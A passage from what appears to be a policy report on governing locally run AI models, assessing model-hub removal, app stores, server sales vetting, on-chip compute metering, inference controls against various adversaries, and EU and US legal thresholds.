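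Removing a model from Hugging Face would do little to stop a determined user. People who already have the model can pass it on directly or upload it to another site, such as ModelScope in China. Automatic blocking is also difficult, because quantizing a model or converting it to another format changes the file, so a list of banned files would quickly go out of date. The site would have to examine what each model does, and volunteers upload far too many models to test them all thoroughly.

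App stores have more control over phones than over laptops. Apple and Google can reject an app that offers an unrestricted model, and most phone owners install apps only from the official store. But Android also allows apps from elsewhere, and owners of ordinary laptops can install almost any program. App stores therefore have the least influence over the machines that can run the most capable local models.

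Device makers can change or remove the models they build into their own products, but those models are too weak for most serious misuse. To control the models people download, a maker would have to restrict which programs its computers could run. That would anger programmers and gamers, and buyers could choose a different brand.

### Sales of large servers

Running a model with a trillion parameters requires a server that costs far more than a gaming computer. Relatively few companies sell such servers, and they could check buyers' identities, much as banks do. Dell already vets orders for its AI servers, but it does so to make sure customers can pay for and install them.

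US export controls already limit which advanced chips China can buy, but they have gaps. As Ansari (2026) explains in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, the rules include no way to confirm who is using a chip after its sale, detect resale through a third country, or stop a buyer from combining many weaker chips. Epoch AI's estimate that smugglers took at least 300,000 H100-equivalents to mainland China suggests that these gaps matter.

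Checks on new servers also miss machines that people already own. The checks would most affect the strongest open-weight models, which need the most memory, but smaller models later match their performance. A seller can judge only the buyer, and a legitimate company may have a dishonest employee.

Monitoring electricity use wouldn't help much with small machines. Ansari considers it suitable for roughly detecting large facilities, but even then it can't distinguish AI training from a climate simulation without other data. To the electricity company, a home workstation that draws 300 watts while running a language model looks the same as one that draws 300 watts while running a game.

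### Mechanisms built into chips

If a chip could itself enforce a rule, it wouldn't matter who owned it. Ansari's hardware paper, from April 2026, describes three ways to measure how much computing a chip does:

- Thousands of small security blocks could sit throughout the chip, each with an allowance that decreases as the chip works. With 10,000 blocks of 40,000 transistors each, they would take up about 0.5% of an H100's transistors.
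- A separate "guarantee processor" in a tamper-proof enclosure could watch all the data going into and out of the chip. It would be easier to protect physically, but an attacker would have only one part to defeat.
- Chipmakers could adapt the performance counters that H100s already contain. This would be the cheapest option and, in Ansari's judgment, the weakest, because engineers designed the counters for finding faults and not to resist tampering.

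None of this is ready. Ansari rates on-chip metering as needing more research and cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development, then another four years before enough of the new chips are in use. Even if chipmakers had started in December 2026, they would reach that point between mid-2032 and late 2034, and older chips would still work without metering.

Metering also suits training better than inference. Generating a token takes roughly two operations for each active parameter, so 400,000 tokens from a 27-billion-parameter model take about 2 × 10¹⁶ operations. The EU's threshold for training the largest models is more than 400 million times as high. A meter set to detect training runs would not register the text a scammer generates in a night, and regulators could not tell from a count of operations whether the text was fraudulent.

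Chips that have off-switches or report their location could help against smuggling and large unlicensed clusters. Putting such controls in gaming cards and laptops would let a government or chipmaker disable millions of personal computers. Owners would have good reason to object, and the controls would give attackers a new target.

### Rules on what users do

Fraud, hacking and blackmail are crimes whether the offender uses ChatGPT, a local model or no AI at all. The laws against them cover every kind of local use, at least in principle, and don't require anyone to monitor people's requests. But they can be enforced only after someone has discovered the crime and identified the offender. Even then, police have little power over propagandists working for a hostile foreign government.

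Governments can also control the things an attacker needs besides the model. Pilz and colleagues suggest restricting laboratory equipment and screening orders for synthetic DNA, so that someone who gets dangerous instructions from a model still can't make the pathogen. Banks can delay suspicious payments, and software companies can release fixes sooner. These measures help against misuse of both hosted and local models, but each covers only one kind of harm.

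Organizations are easier to regulate than individuals. AI companies cannot see how a hospital uses a model in its own server room, but a regulator can require the hospital to keep logs, limit who uses the model and submit to inspections, as it may already do for patient records. In this report's central estimate, organizations' servers process about 72% of the tokens on owned machines, and built-in models process another 15%. People running their own models, who are the hardest to oversee, account for the remaining 13%, or about 0.05% of the world's tokens.

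### How well the controls on served models would hold

*Beyond Training*, a September 2026 paper by Ansari, describes twenty controls on inference. Six monitor use, seven verify claims about use and seven enforce limits. Fifteen of the twenty already have a commercial foundation, two could be ready in two to three years, two need longer research and one is speculative.

These ratings describe only whether the technology exists, so Ansari also rates whether each control would stop opponents with different roles and resources. The table shows how many of the twenty controls are adequate against customers who misuse a service, and how many against operators who run the model themselves or serve it to others.

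| Opponent | Few resources | Moderate resources | Resources of a state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer | 13 | 6 | 3 |
| Operator | 9 | 2 | 0 |

A state can run the model on its own servers, where it can turn off the filters and falsify the logs. Ansari rates seventeen of the controls as inadequate against a state and the other three as only partial protection. One of the three is cryptographic signing, which lets others check that a record of an agent's actions is genuine. Another is running the model in a secure part of the chip that can prove which model it ran. The third is rate limiting, which Ansari includes because a state would still need commercial platforms to operate at commercial scale, but that rating seems generous for a state that owns enough chips.

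The first column is too optimistic for local use. Nine controls are rated adequate against an operator with few resources, but the ratings cover only commercial services. Most of these controls could not be applied to a student running a model on a gaming card, who also has few resources. The ratings are also mainly one person's judgment. A second rater checked the technical readiness of seven controls and gave five of them the same rating.

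For models that run on private machines, Ansari falls back on hardware controls. But according to the April paper, cloud companies' records don't cover machines on customers' own premises, and on-chip metering still needs years of work. Neither set of controls currently covers home users.

### Where the law attaches

The EU AI Act's strictest rules for general-purpose models depend on how much computation was used in training. A model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is presumed to pose "systemic risk", and its developer must assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents. According to Ansari, the threshold rule contains nothing about inference. The developer of a large open-weight model therefore has duties under the rule, but someone who only downloads and runs the model does not.

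This threshold will miss increasingly capable models over time. Ansari estimates that the computation needed to train a model to a given level of ability falls about threefold a year, so an ability that takes 10²⁵ operations to reach in 2026 could take about a ninth as many in 2028. A developer can also stay below the threshold by using less computation in training and more when the model answers. Some researchers want to raise the threshold to 10²⁶ because the largest training runs keep growing. That would keep the rule focused on the newest models but exempt more of the open-weight models that organizations can run themselves.

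The Act has separate rules for high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants. These rules depend on what a system does, so an employer can't avoid them by moving the model to its own server. But a regulator would have to find out about the system before it could enforce them, and there would be no hosting company to report it.

In the United States, Executive Order 14110 of 2023 required developers to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and cloud companies to check the identity of foreign customers. It also covered computing clusters capable of more than 10²⁰ operations a second, or roughly 50,000 H100s. An eight-chip server large enough to run Kimi K2.6 has less than a two-thousandth of that capacity. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but export controls on chip sales remain. Britain relies on developers to voluntarily let its AI Security Institute test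 models before release, after which testing can no longer stop an open-weight model from spreading.
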